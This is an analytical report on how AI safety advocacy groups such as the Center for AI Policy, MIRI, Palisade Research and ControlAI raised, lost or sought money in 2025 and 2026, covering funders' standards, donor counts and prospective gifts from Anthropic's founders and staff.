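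The Center for AI Policy is not quite comparable to MIRI, because it never did alignment research and had no research donors to lose. Its first executive director, Thomas Larsen, was a former technical AI safety researcher, however, according to a 2023 job advertisement from the center.

### Two years in Washington

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers. In its launch announcement that August, it said it wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". It proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and shut down development in a clear emergency. It also promised to tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction.

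The center's first money came from private donors and the grant program Lightspeed Grants. Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of Lightspeed's 2023 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the center probably depended on him from the beginning. In 2024 the fund recommended $288,000 for the center, enough to pay for about two months of work at its 2025 size.

The center's policy demands were much milder than MIRI's. By 2025 its main proposal was mandatory private audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate. A donor who disliked MIRI's call for a worldwide halt had less reason to object to this. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had succeeded Larsen as executive director, wrote that congressional staff responded to talk of a ban or a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

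In two years the center held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events. News outlets quoted it in 46 pieces. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. It was the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. These figures show that the center could get meetings, but they are weaker evidence of influence. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices in public, so outsiders could not ask them how much the edits mattered.

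### The money runs out

In 2024 Green-Lowe found hiring much harder than fundraising. Recruiting one new employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's annual salary took about one. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. The center reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, and that year its funding fell by more than half.

In May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public. The center needed at least $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 in cash, and would have to close within 30 days. He said this was not a planning failure, because the team's size had looked modest by the standards of 2024. But donors who had decided in half an hour could change their minds just as quickly, and by then the center had no guaranteed income.

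Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had refused, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors), Macroscopic Ventures (another AI safety funder), and MIRI. MIRI was spending down its reserves and was not mainly a grantmaker, which is enough to explain its refusal. It is unlikely to have refused because it disapproved of advocacy, since it had made advocacy its own priority two years earlier.

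The center still had five possible sources of money, but even generous grants from all five would barely have covered the year. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June. SFF had said it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s, and it would probably not pay before September. One private donor had promised money for a sister charity that the center was setting up, but the IRS had not yet processed the charity's application.

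The center asked the public for money as a last resort. Green-Lowe later wrote that it had never considered the public a promising source of large sums. The center's website accepted gifts of up to $10,000, so it would have needed at least 14 gifts of that size a month to cover its costs.

After the closure, the Center for AI Policy reported that it had laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills and support a network of volunteers. To start again, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or a minimum of about $900,000.

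The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not list the center among its 2025 grants, but the center had already closed by then, so the fund's evaluators may never have had to decide whether to fund it. They still supported advocacy. Their recommendations included $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which works to pass state AI safety laws.

MIRI's 2024 donations would have covered less than half a year of the center's costs, but MIRI could draw on its reserves, while the center had enough money for about five weeks. MIRI had received its large gifts before it became an advocacy group, which partly explains the difference.

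### The center's faults and the funders' standards

A former staff member later published an account of why the center closed. According to this account, the center's biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly. It put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and it lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganization solved only some of these problems. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the center's mission, and two founding members left early.

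When the former employee started writing, they believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funders replied that the center's own shortcomings were the main problem. The former employee then gave those shortcomings more weight and concluded that few funders rejected advocacy entirely, but many demanded a quality that very few advocacy groups could reach. This change makes the account more believable, because a former employee had reason to blame the funders.

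*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts (Green-Lowe, 2025), includes the email in which Open Philanthropy turned the center down. Open Philanthropy thought highly of the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and considered its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. It also said it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, because grants to them were more sensitive and their tax status made donors scarce. This is the clearest direct evidence that a major funder judged such groups by a stricter standard.

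Open Philanthropy added that an ordinary nonprofit could do what the center was good at, such as developing detailed policies. This argument had some merit. The center's reported lobbying spending for one quarter of 2025 was equivalent to nearly $300,000 a year, while a charity with its budget could legally have spent about $230,000. As a charity, the center would have had to lobby somewhat less and stop endorsing candidates for Congress, which it had done twice, but foundations could have given it unrestricted money.

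Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, had different objections. One worried that the center was confusing unreliable AI with AI that might kill everyone, and that it would weaken its warnings to gain influence. Another, who had worked at the center until February 2024, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. Open Philanthropy doubted that the center was good enough at politics, while the first manager feared it was becoming too political, so fixing one problem might well have made the other worse.

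Larsen's departure in the spring of 2024 may also have reduced support for the center. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and wanted to return to research and writing. Green-Lowe thought funders had relied far too heavily on this one fact. One reader suspected that money had come easily at first because people in AI safety knew and trusted Larsen. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, since SFF recommended its $288,000 in the second half of 2024, after Larsen had left.

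Another reader of the appeal argued that when every major funder has passed over a group, a donor who knows less than they do should suspect that they had a good reason, particularly as funders rarely criticize applicants in public. The reader added that if politics were the only obstacle, funders could have quietly recommended the center to donors with more freedom. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted specific criticism, such as the names of people the center had offended, but that nobody had offered him any. His complaint about the funders is fair, but a donor can't tell from it whether they misjudged the center.

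At least one large donor did tell Green-Lowe that it assessed groups by estimating how much good their proposed laws would do and how close those laws had come to passing. Green-Lowe argued that the center's proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good if they did. The center also expected to matter most after a disaster made Congress willing to act, because it would already have a finished bill and friendly staff in many offices. A donor who looks at how close a bill has come to passing will give almost no credit for this preparation until the disaster happens. However, almost any unsuccessful lobbying group could make the same defense.

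At least one other advocacy applicant had trouble too. Green-Lowe spoke to a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who had more than 15 years of experience in public advocacy and wanted to start a communications project on AI safety. Open Philanthropy talked with the director for several weeks, then turned the project down without a detailed explanation. Apart Research, a technical research group, also complained of shallow reviews and little feedback from Open Philanthropy.

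### Two objections to funding advocacy

The former employee thought two worries explained the high standard. One was that advocacy groups compete for officials' limited attention. If a weak group meets with a congressional aide, a better group may not get the next meeting. The former employee replied that groups compete mainly with other causes and their opponents, and that a good meeting can make an official want more of them. In February 2025, for example, Representative Bill Foster came to an event where student groups demonstrated AI risks, and he later attended other AI safety events.

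One congressman is weak evidence, and Foster may have been interested already. The same account cites Green-Lowe's estimate that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single half-hour meeting could use up all of that time, which supports the objection. The objection is weaker for the aides responsible for AI policy, because the center met most of them about once a quarter, so they had time for more than one conversation.

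The second worry was that advocacy could backfire, either by making AI safety a partisan issue or by helping to pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. A failed campaign can make things harder for everyone who comes later, a risk that failed research usually doesn't carry beyond its own wasted budget. The former employee took this worry more seriously than the first and agreed that it justified a higher standard for advocacy than for research, but not as high as the one funders had set.

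The reply to concerns about partisanship was that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so advocates who worked with both parties might reduce the danger. The center had worked with both, and one of the two candidates it endorsed was a Republican, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey. This argument helps only groups that funders trust to be careful, so it can't show that a particular group deserves money.

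The former employee suggested that legislators could guard against bad laws by adding an expiry date or requiring Congress to renew them, and that critics should point to the provisions that worried them. Green-Lowe pointed out to a critic that the center's own bill let the new regulator update its technical thresholds as AI changed. But Green-Lowe also wanted to concentrate on Congress because it very rarely repeals its own laws. That permanence increases both the value of success and the harm from mistakes.

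### Green-Lowe's case against the grantmakers

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that funders gave too little to advocacy because most of the staff who chose grants were researchers, who found research easier to appreciate. To test this, Green-Lowe looked up the grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF on LinkedIn and their employers' websites.

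To count as an advocacy expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a political position. Research at a Washington think tank did not count. Green-Lowe counted each doubtful case as half an expert and each person with about a year of political experience as 15 percent of one.

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
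|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Possible advocacy expertise | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Total | 31 | 5.0 | 19.0 |

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends heavily on the five doubtful cases, which included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. It falls to 2.2 if all five count as advocates and rises to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. Green-Lowe also counted a few recent graduates as researchers and left out SFF's anonymous evaluators. Researchers still outnumber advocates on any reasonable count.

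It is harder to show that this caused the funding gap. Green-Lowe had separately estimated that AI governance employed about three researchers for every advocate, and he thought researchers probably preferred to fund people like themselves. But the whole field grew out of research, which could explain both ratios. Funders also consulted outside political advisers, although Green-Lowe believed many of them were too junior. SFF's record fits the theory a little better, since Green-Lowe rated its political expertise above average and it had funded several lobbying groups.

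Green-Lowe also complained that funders used no written scoring system. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants earned a set number of points for results such as enrolling clients in health insurance. He argued that similar rules would make AI safety grantmakers explain their choices and notice their biases. A housing program can count the people it houses, but Green-Lowe himself wrote that AI governance gives funders almost no feedback on which grants have worked. Without that feedback, funders cannot know how many points to award for work such as meeting with a senator.

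Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders before publication. Several corrected errors, but by his account none answered the main criticism. Some individual grantmakers did respond. One feared that groups would chase any published target, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and another had come to think that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate reliably that grantmakers mostly had to use their judgment. Someone else warned that public criticism would make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted.

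Funders had begun to hire such people. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision against the center, and Longview was advertising for a specialist in US AI policy by June. Green-Lowe welcomed both steps but thought they were too small and too late.

### How much money goes to advocacy

The former employee also estimated the share of AI safety money that goes to direct advocacy, roughly the work that 501(c)(4)s do. Direct advocacy received less than 2 percent of publicly listed grant money. Allowing for unlisted grants and individual donors, the former employee was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the funders suggested 1 to 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent. The former employee put total spending on AI safety at about $800 million a year, so 2.5 percent would be about $20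 million.

The $20 million figure could easily be several times too high or too low. By the same account, total spending might be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy spending might be as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million. Some funders say they might not publish political grants, so public lists are a particularly poor guide to this kind of work. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund and SFF together gave about $5.8 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy. That is 0.7 percent of $800 million, so the estimate for publicly listed grants is at least plausible.

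The 2 percent figure also depends heavily on its definition, which leaves out most advocacy by charities, including nearly everything MIRI does. It compares lobbying groups with all AI safety spending, most of which pays for things other than policy. Green-Lowe's ratio of three researchers to one advocate covers only AI governance, where advocates would make up a quarter of the staff. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic. Both comparisons show advocacy receiving less than research, but the 2 percent figure makes the gap look much larger than a broader definition would.

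The account also covers funders that have received less attention than Open Philanthropy and SFF. The Future of Life Institute has its own 501(c)(4) and rarely funds others, although it had recently given money to Encode. Longview lists no grants to 501(c)(4)s, but it doesn't publish most of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund seemed never to have funded a 501(c)(4) and seemed unlikely to start. Its managers once published lists of grants they might make with different budgets, and Green-Lowe found no direct political advocacy among the 20 examples. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, showed no sign of moving toward advocacy.

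Founders Pledge excludes 501(c)(4)s from both its AI recommendations and its fund for global catastrophic risks. It has still supported advocacy by a charity, as Palisade's largest listed donor in 2024. The Center for AI Policy had tried to become eligible for such funding by setting up its own charity, but it ran out of cash before the IRS approved the application.

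## December 2025: MIRI asks the public for $6 million

Six months after the Center for AI Policy ran out of money, MIRI held its first public fundraiser since 2019, though it still had enough money for more than a year. It asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, almost half of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). About 350 other donors supplied the rest, and a few dozen of them probably gave most of it.

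### How MIRI set the target

MIRI aims to hold two years of spending in reserve. In its appeal, MIRI said it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. Its median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, so it needed $16 million in reserve, $6 million more than it expected to have.

SFF had promised $1.6 million of the $6 million if other donors gave the same amount by December 31, which left $4.4 million for those donors to give. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would have brought its reserves to $20 million. That would last two years at $10 million a year, roughly the most MIRI thought it might spend in 2026.

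The table splits the median 2026 budget into staff and other costs, in millions of dollars. MIRI rounded the figures, so they do not add up exactly.

| Area | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Research, including most governance work | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Between $0.6 million and $1 million of the staff costs was for new hires. Without them, MIRI would still have spent at least $7 million, about as much as in 2025. Even without growing, it needed far more from donors than they had given in 2024. A fully successful appeal would have covered only nine months of the 2026 budget, and MIRI would have had to raise similar sums every year to keep two years of reserves.

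At $8 million a year, MIRI's $10 million would have lasted until about the end of March 2027, so it was not at risk of closing that winter. A gift in December 2025 would have let it hire sooner and spend less of 2026 raising money. A large gift to the Center for AI Policy in May 2025, by contrast, might have kept the center open. Donors may find MIRI's need less compelling than a rescue, but the center's experience shows the danger of waiting until the money is nearly gone.

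### What MIRI offered donors

MIRI's main evidence that it could do advocacy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views, and members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime". The book became a bestseller, but its sales would bring MIRI no net income, so MIRI needed donations as much as before.

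MIRI also described its contacts with officials. A few days before the appeal, Malo Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team had spoken to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about ways to verify what countries do with AI. The team had also joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI and tried to make the code more relevant to AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

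These contacts, like the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings, are better evidence of access than of influence. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently and that it did not know how much political interest would lead to action. Donors could at least read the book and the governance papers themselves, whereas much of the center's work had taken place in private meetings.

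MIRI wanted to use new funding to expand its communications team of about seven people. It planned to hire someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked, and someone to keep in touch with journalists, other organizations and safety teams at AI companies. It would hire one or two people or many more, depending partly on how much the appeal raised. The team would produce less new material and give more help to people already warning their own audiences about superintelligence.

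For its governance work, MIRI was looking for researchers, people with policy experience and writers who could explain technical ideas. It also wanted more spokespeople, because Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had held most of the meetings with officials.

MIRI had not yet hired anyone to measure its communications, so donors had to decide whether to give with little evidence of which parts of the campaign worked.

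### Most of the money came in the last week

The appeal began slowly. At one point the total stood at $547,024, half of it matching money. One reader projected that donors would give only about $368,000 by the deadline, which would have cost MIRI more than $1.2 million of the match. Donors eventually gave almost five times the projected amount. The table, based on figures from MIRI's retrospective, shows how late the money came.

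| Period | Donations | Match still unclaimed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 25 | $514,853 | $1,085,147 |
| December 25 to 30 | $705,157 | $379,990 |
| December 31 | $582,427 | $0 |

MIRI secured the full match only on the last day. In January 2026, it first counted just over $1.6 million in donations, barely enough for the full match. It later added checks that donors had mailed before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds, which brought the total to $1,802,437.

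MIRI attributed the late rush to donors who wanted to help secure the match. But many Americans give at the end of December to deduct the gift from that year's income. Wealthy donors had a further reason to hurry in 2025, because less generous deduction rules took effect on January 1. The rush is therefore weak evidence of how much the match added.

The appeal raised $3,402,437, or 56.7 percent of its target, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). (MIRI also published a total of $3,409,437, which counts the award at the exact $1,607,000 that SFF recommended.) The percentage overstates the public response because SFF had made its pledge before the appeal began. Other donors gave 41 percent of the $4.4 million that MIRI wanted from them.

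MIRI's claim that the appeal was its largest ever is true only if the match counts. In 2017 donors gave about $2.2 million, roughly $400,000 more than in 2025, before a $300,000 match from three professional poker players. Cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of the 2017 total, and MIRI noted that the crypto market was weak in late 2025. The 2025 donations alone were still three times the total, including matching money, that MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported for the 2019 appeal.

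### Old and new donors

Of the roughly 350 donors, 155 had given to MIRI before. They gave about $1.1 million, or 62 percent of the money donated, an average of $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and gave about $685,000, an average of $3,500 each. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, so there may have been more donors and the averages may have been lower.

Most people probably gave much less than these averages. About 50 gave roughly $5,000 or more. In 2017, donors who gave between $500 and $5,000 averaged about $1,500. If the roughly 300 smaller donors of 2025 averaged the same, they gave $450,000 and the 50 larger donors gave $1.35 million, three-quarters of the total. The larger donors' share was probably even higher, since most of the 2017 donors gave less than $500.

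The results show that at least some earlier supporters were willing to pay for advocacy, but not what proportion stayed, because MIRI did not report how many earlier donors gave nothing. Even if all 155 returning donors also gave in 2017, about 200 of that year's 358 donors did not give to the 2025 appeal.

The change of course does not explain all of those losses. Over eight years, some donors must have lost interest, found other causes or had less to give. MIRI had also lost donors when it did only research. Its 2019 appeal drew about a quarter fewer donors than its 2018 appeal. Some of the missing donors may have given at other times of the year, or decided that an organization with $10 million did not need their help.

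The donors counted as returning in 2025 did not necessarily all support MIRI's old research. Some may have first given in 2023 or 2024, after MIRI had turned to advocacy.

MIRI had about as many donors as in 2017 and 2018, when far fewer people had heard of it. More than half were new, which is encouraging for an organization that had changed its purpose, but they roughly replaced the donors who did not return. MIRI had hoped in 2024 that money might become easier to find, but a bestselling book and millions of views had not yet noticeably enlarged its donor base.

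### What prospective donors asked

One reader of the appeal wanted a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the previous several years. The reader thought secrecy might be acceptable to a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. Several donors had made a similar complaint to MIRI in 2019.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the main reason for the missing list was not secrecy but MIRI's wish to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. MIRI was therefore looking for donors who would fund a series of experiments and accept that many would fail. The employee said that people who wanted to buy a specific result should give less to MIRI.

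The reader replied that other nonprofits also changed projects often but still explained their successes and failures to donors. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had worked, how MIRI could tell, and what those projects showed about its ability to carry out the next ones.

In reply, the employee named the agent foundations research and the book as clear successes, and said that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been worth attempting but had produced essentially nothing. The employee drew a few lessons, including that a project needs someone in charge with a clear vision, and that small, well-defined projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. But the employee thought only the book was much of a guide to MIRI's next projects.

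The employee's answer was candid, but it didn't explain how MIRI could tell whether the book had achieved its purpose, which is the part of the question that matters most for advocacy. MIRI's appeal described media coverage as only a means to its goal of a world that understands the danger and responds to it. Sales and interviews show that MIRI can attract attention, an important skill for a campaign, but they are weak evidence of whether governments will act.

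MIRI was in effect asking donors to trust its staff. Its largest donors of 2021 may already have given on that basis. Someone who knows the staff or has followed their work for years can trust them more easily than a stranger who has just read the book.

Another critic attacked the book's argument, citing a hostile review. The critic objected that MIRI had reached much the same conclusion before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, became dominant, and had never explained why the conclusion still held. The critic also doubted that MIRI took criticism well enough to persuade the public. The $6 million to $10 million could otherwise help very poor people, farm animals or other AI safety groups, so donors ought to examine MIRI's case closely.

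The employee replied that the argument had never depended on how anyone built the AI. A very capable system would be hard to make safe even if people designed every part of it, the employee said, and deep learning made things worse because nobody fully understands the systems it produces. The critic later admitted to misremembering important details of old exchanges with Yudkowsky, which weakened the claim that Yudkowsky had changed his views without explanation. The point about scrutiny still stands, because donors who fund a campaign to spread an argument need to be more confident in it than donors who fund research into whether it is right.

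Other readers asked why MIRI was promoting the appeal so little. One guessed, calling it pure speculation, that MIRI might have wealthy donors ready to step in if the appeal failed. In January, a donor offered $2.9 million to help MIRI reach its target. MIRI wrote that the donor had approached it and that it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, so there is no sign that MIRI had arranged the gift in advance.

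The employee's comments suggest a partial explanation. MIRI had modest hopes for the forum where that discussion took place because most people there wanted to measure what their money achieved. It had posted there mainly to reach the few who liked its approach, and because of the communities' shared history. This does not explain why so few of the many more people who had read the book or watched the interviews donated.

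### Palisade Research's appeal

Palisade Research announced its own appeal on December 18, 2025. It aimed to raise $1,133,000 by the end of March 2026 to claim SFF's full match of the same amount, for a total of nearly $2.3 million.

Palisade Research needed the money sooner. It told donors in December that it had enough for about seven months. Raising enough to receive the full match would help it operate through 2026, hire two to four research engineers and add two or three people to explain its work to the public. It planned to make videos and other media, and to continue briefing officials. It wrote that it had briefed members of both houses of Congress and officials in the executive branch, and that members of Congress had repeatedly cited its research.

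Palisade's request was easier for donors who funded research to accept than MIRI's. Palisade offered to run more experiments on AI systems, including new work on what motivates them, and to publicize the results. A donor who cared mostly about the experiments could still see what the money would buy. MIRI's largest budget item was outreach, and most of what it called research was meant to support political action.

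There is too little information to tell whether this difference helped Palisade raise money. One online campaign page for Palisade Research recorded $52,667, less than 5 percent of the amount needed for the full match. But the page counted only gifts made through it, and Palisade had also invited donors to contact it directly, as people making large gifts often do. The appeal therefore raised at least $52,667, but the page doesn't show whether Palisade met the match.

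Palisade carried out part of its communications plan on February 19, 2026, more than a month before the match deadline, by launching a YouTube channel with a major video project. It had already been working on the project for some time, so the launch is not evidence that the appeal had succeeded.

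## 2026: large individual gifts and the wealth of AI company staff

MIRI's December appeal ended $2.6 million short of its target, and it expected to spend much of 2026 looking for more money. Early in the year, however, two donors gave it $12.9 million, about seven times what roughly 350 people had given in December. Also in 2026, ControlAI asked wealthy donors for $50 million annually, and Anthropic's stock market listing gave its founders and many of its staff the means to become large donors.

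### MIRI's reserves roughly triple

In January an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the appeal. MIRI had by then counted just over $1.6 million in donations, or about $3.2 million with the match, so the offer would bring the total past $6 million. Shortly afterwards MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The only larger gift it has announced is the $15.6 million in cryptocurrency it received in May 2021.

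The table adds the new money to what MIRI had expected to hold at the end of 2025 if its appeal raised nothing.

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Expected reserves without the appeal | 10.0 |
| Donations to the December appeal | 1.8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | 1.6 |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 |
| Total | 26.3 |

MIRI wrote that its reserves had roughly tripled. The table shows an increase to 2.6 times the starting amount, but the top figure of $10 million was a forecast, and MIRI may have ended the year with less.

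At the $8 million a year that MIRI planned to spend, $26.3 million would last from the start of 2026 until about April 2029, but it would fall below MIRI's usual two years of reserves in the spring of 2027. At $10 million a year, the most MIRI thought it might spend, the money would run out in August 2028. Even with the gifts, MIRI would therefore have to raise more money long before it risked closing if it wanted to keep its usual reserves.

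MIRI last held this much money at the end of 2021. Donors in 2026 could see that MIRI had been doing advocacy for three years, so their gifts are much better evidence that rich donors will fund advocacy than the reserves MIRI drew on in 2023 and 2024.

However, they are evidence about very few donors. Moskovitz and the anonymous donor supplied 79 percent of the $16.3 million MIRI raised from December onward, and donors to the public appeal supplied 11 percent.

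### Whose money the $10 million was

MIRI credited the $10 million to Moskovitz by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. In the same announcement, it thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for the match rather than Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money. MIRI was evidently distinguishing between funding bodies and the people behind them, so the $10 million was most likely a personal gift. This is not certain, because people often describe a foundation's money as its founder's. If Good Ventures paid, the grant should eventually appear in the foundation's tax return for 2026.

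The difference matters most to other advocacy groups. If Coefficient Giving had recommended the grant, its staff would have compared MIRI with other uses of the money and chosen MIRI, so similar groups could reasonably have expected to be considered too. A personal gift shows only the donor's opinion of MIRI and creates no expectation of renewal.

Moskovitz is an insider at Coefficient Giving, though. *Dustin Moskovitz*, a staff page from when the organization was called Open Philanthropy, lists him as a board member and a main funder. He had disagreed with its program officers before, so the gift could reflect another disagreement as easily as a new policy they shared.

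Moskovitz is not known to have explained publicly why he gave. The gift is hard to reconcile with one of his earlier reasons for caution, that he did not want to answer publicly for what grantees did. A named gift of $10 million to the best-known advocates of halting AI ties him to them more closely than a Good Ventures grant would have. Either he had become less worried about this or he had come to think MIRI's work was worth answering for. Coefficient Giving's staff had raised the other main reason for caution, uncertainty about which policies would help, and his gift does not resolve it.

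The $10 million equaled 15 months of MIRI's spending, but it was also a small gift by his standards. Coacci put the couple's giving in 2025 at more than $600 million, so the gift was less than 2 percent of a year's total. A donor who gives on that scale can fund an advocacy group generously without having decided what he thinks of advocacy.

### ControlAI asks for $50 million a year

ControlAI wants much more money than MIRI and has fewer ways to raise it. Its parent company, Conjecture, had well-known investors, but there is no sign that any of them paid for the campaign. ControlAI's funding plan of April 2026 lists no donors and no total raised.

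The plan has enough detail for a rough estimate of ControlAI's spending. ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Miotti and colleagues wrote that with $50 million they could pay members of the public awareness team between $100,000 and $200,000 each, slightly more than current pay. The payroll was therefore probably below $3 million. ControlAI's messages also appeared on American screens about 200 million times, some of them without payment. Buying all of those appearances at the plan's average YouTube price of $9 per thousand would have cost $1.8 million. ControlAI was probably spending a few million dollars a year, so it was asking donors to fund roughly a tenfold expansion.

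About $16 million of the $50 million would buy advertising. The rest would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, six to approach state legislators, offices in the other G7 countries, and other expenses. The authors call $50 million a very rough figure and say the right amount could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. ControlAI would need the $50 million every year, which is six times MIRI's 2026 budget and nearly 80 percent of everything SFF recommended in its 2026 Main Round.

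ControlAI's estimated chance of achieving a ban rises from about 10 percent with $50 million a year to about 30 percent with $500 million. On these numbers, each percentage point costs $5 million a year for the first 10 and $22.5 million a year for the next 20, so early donors get the most for their money. At the higher level, ControlAI would also want to fund other organizations, so its largest donors would partly be paying it to act as a grantmaker.

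Readers on the forum where ControlAI posted the plan objected to the odds. The original title gave a 10 percent chance of a ban for $50 million a year, a figure based mostly on gut feeling. One reader complained that the text did not explain why the higher estimate was 30 percent rather than 3 percent or 0.3 percent. One co-author replied that two of them had guessed separately and both reached figures near 10 and 30 percent. He had first tried to estimate the chance of passing each obstacle, but stopped because adding more obstacles can make such an estimate arbitrarily low. ControlAI changed the title, and the reader withdrew a vote against the post.

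Two colleagues who share a strategy are likely to make similar guesses, so their agreement adds little evidence. Another reply in ControlAI's defense was that people on that forum constantly state gut feelings as percentages. They do, but most of them are not using the number to ask for $50 million. If the real chance were 0.1 percent, a donor would be buying a hundredth of the chance ControlAI offered, and the plan gives no way to tell which figure is right.

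The critic more usefully suggested that ControlAI publish forecasts of its costs and results, then show how accurate they were. ControlAI already counts the lawmakers who support its campaign and those who speak publicly about extinction. A donor could pay for a smaller expansion, see whether those counts rise as predicted, and then decide whether to fund the rest. This would test whether ControlAI can grow, but not whether winning over more lawmakers leads to a ban.

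The price is also higher than the headline figure. One condition of the 10 percent estimate is being able to keep raising money at this level if an agreement takes longer than a year. The stated hope is for a ban within "the next few years", and three years would cost $150 million.

Some readers doubted that the money would do any good. One argued that earlier warnings about AI had led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could likewise start an arms race. Another pointed out that calling a plan "worth a shot" makes sense only if failure does little harm. An author answered that everyone would die without a worldwide ban, and that no ban was possible unless the public understood the danger. This may convince a donor who shares the first belief, but a donor who is less certain has to subtract the possible harm from the value of the gift.

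ControlAI's minimum gift is $100,000, so it would need 500 gifts of that size each year to reach $50 million. Only about 50 people were willing to give $5,000 in response to MIRI's appeal. Refusing small gifts probably costs ControlAI little for now. It has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2 percent of them contact a lawmaker when asked. If the same share gave $50 each, the total would be $180,000. But ControlAI hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year of getting its larger budget, and the same response rate would then bring in $2 million. Small gifts would also give it donors who are not rich, which is useful to a group that says it speaks for the public.

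For comparison, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, said Washington lobbyists earned nearly $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. He expected AI companies to spend more on lobbying whether or not ControlAI raised the money it sought.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

The AI industry is the most likely source of new gifts on this scale. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, a record. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

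Little of this money was available by December. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reported in October that the Public Benefit Fund still needed shareholders' approval after the listing. The fund may also pay people AI has harmed directly, so nonprofits won't necessarily receive all of its money.

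Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Both figures are projections of what people intend to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to give away their fortunes.

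Even one thousandth of the $37 billion would be $37 million, nearly twice the former Center for AI Policy employee's 2025 best guess for a year of spending on direct advocacy. But there is little evidence that donors will choose advocacy. The people Pollard interviewed talked mostly about poverty and animal welfare, and the one specific gift in the article, from an unnamed Anthropic founder, is for a children's savings program. The article mentions no gift to a group that wants to slow or stop AI.

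How employees give will also affect which groups can benefit. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. Employees who move shares into these funds for tax reasons in 2027, before thinking about which groups to support, will have largely ruled out giving those shares to lobbying organizations such as ControlAI. Charities that do advocacy are well placed to receive that money later.

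### Election money arrives first

AI company money has so far reached advocacy most visibly through elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which was a quarter of what that group had raised by June 2026 and twice Moskovitz's gift to MIRI.

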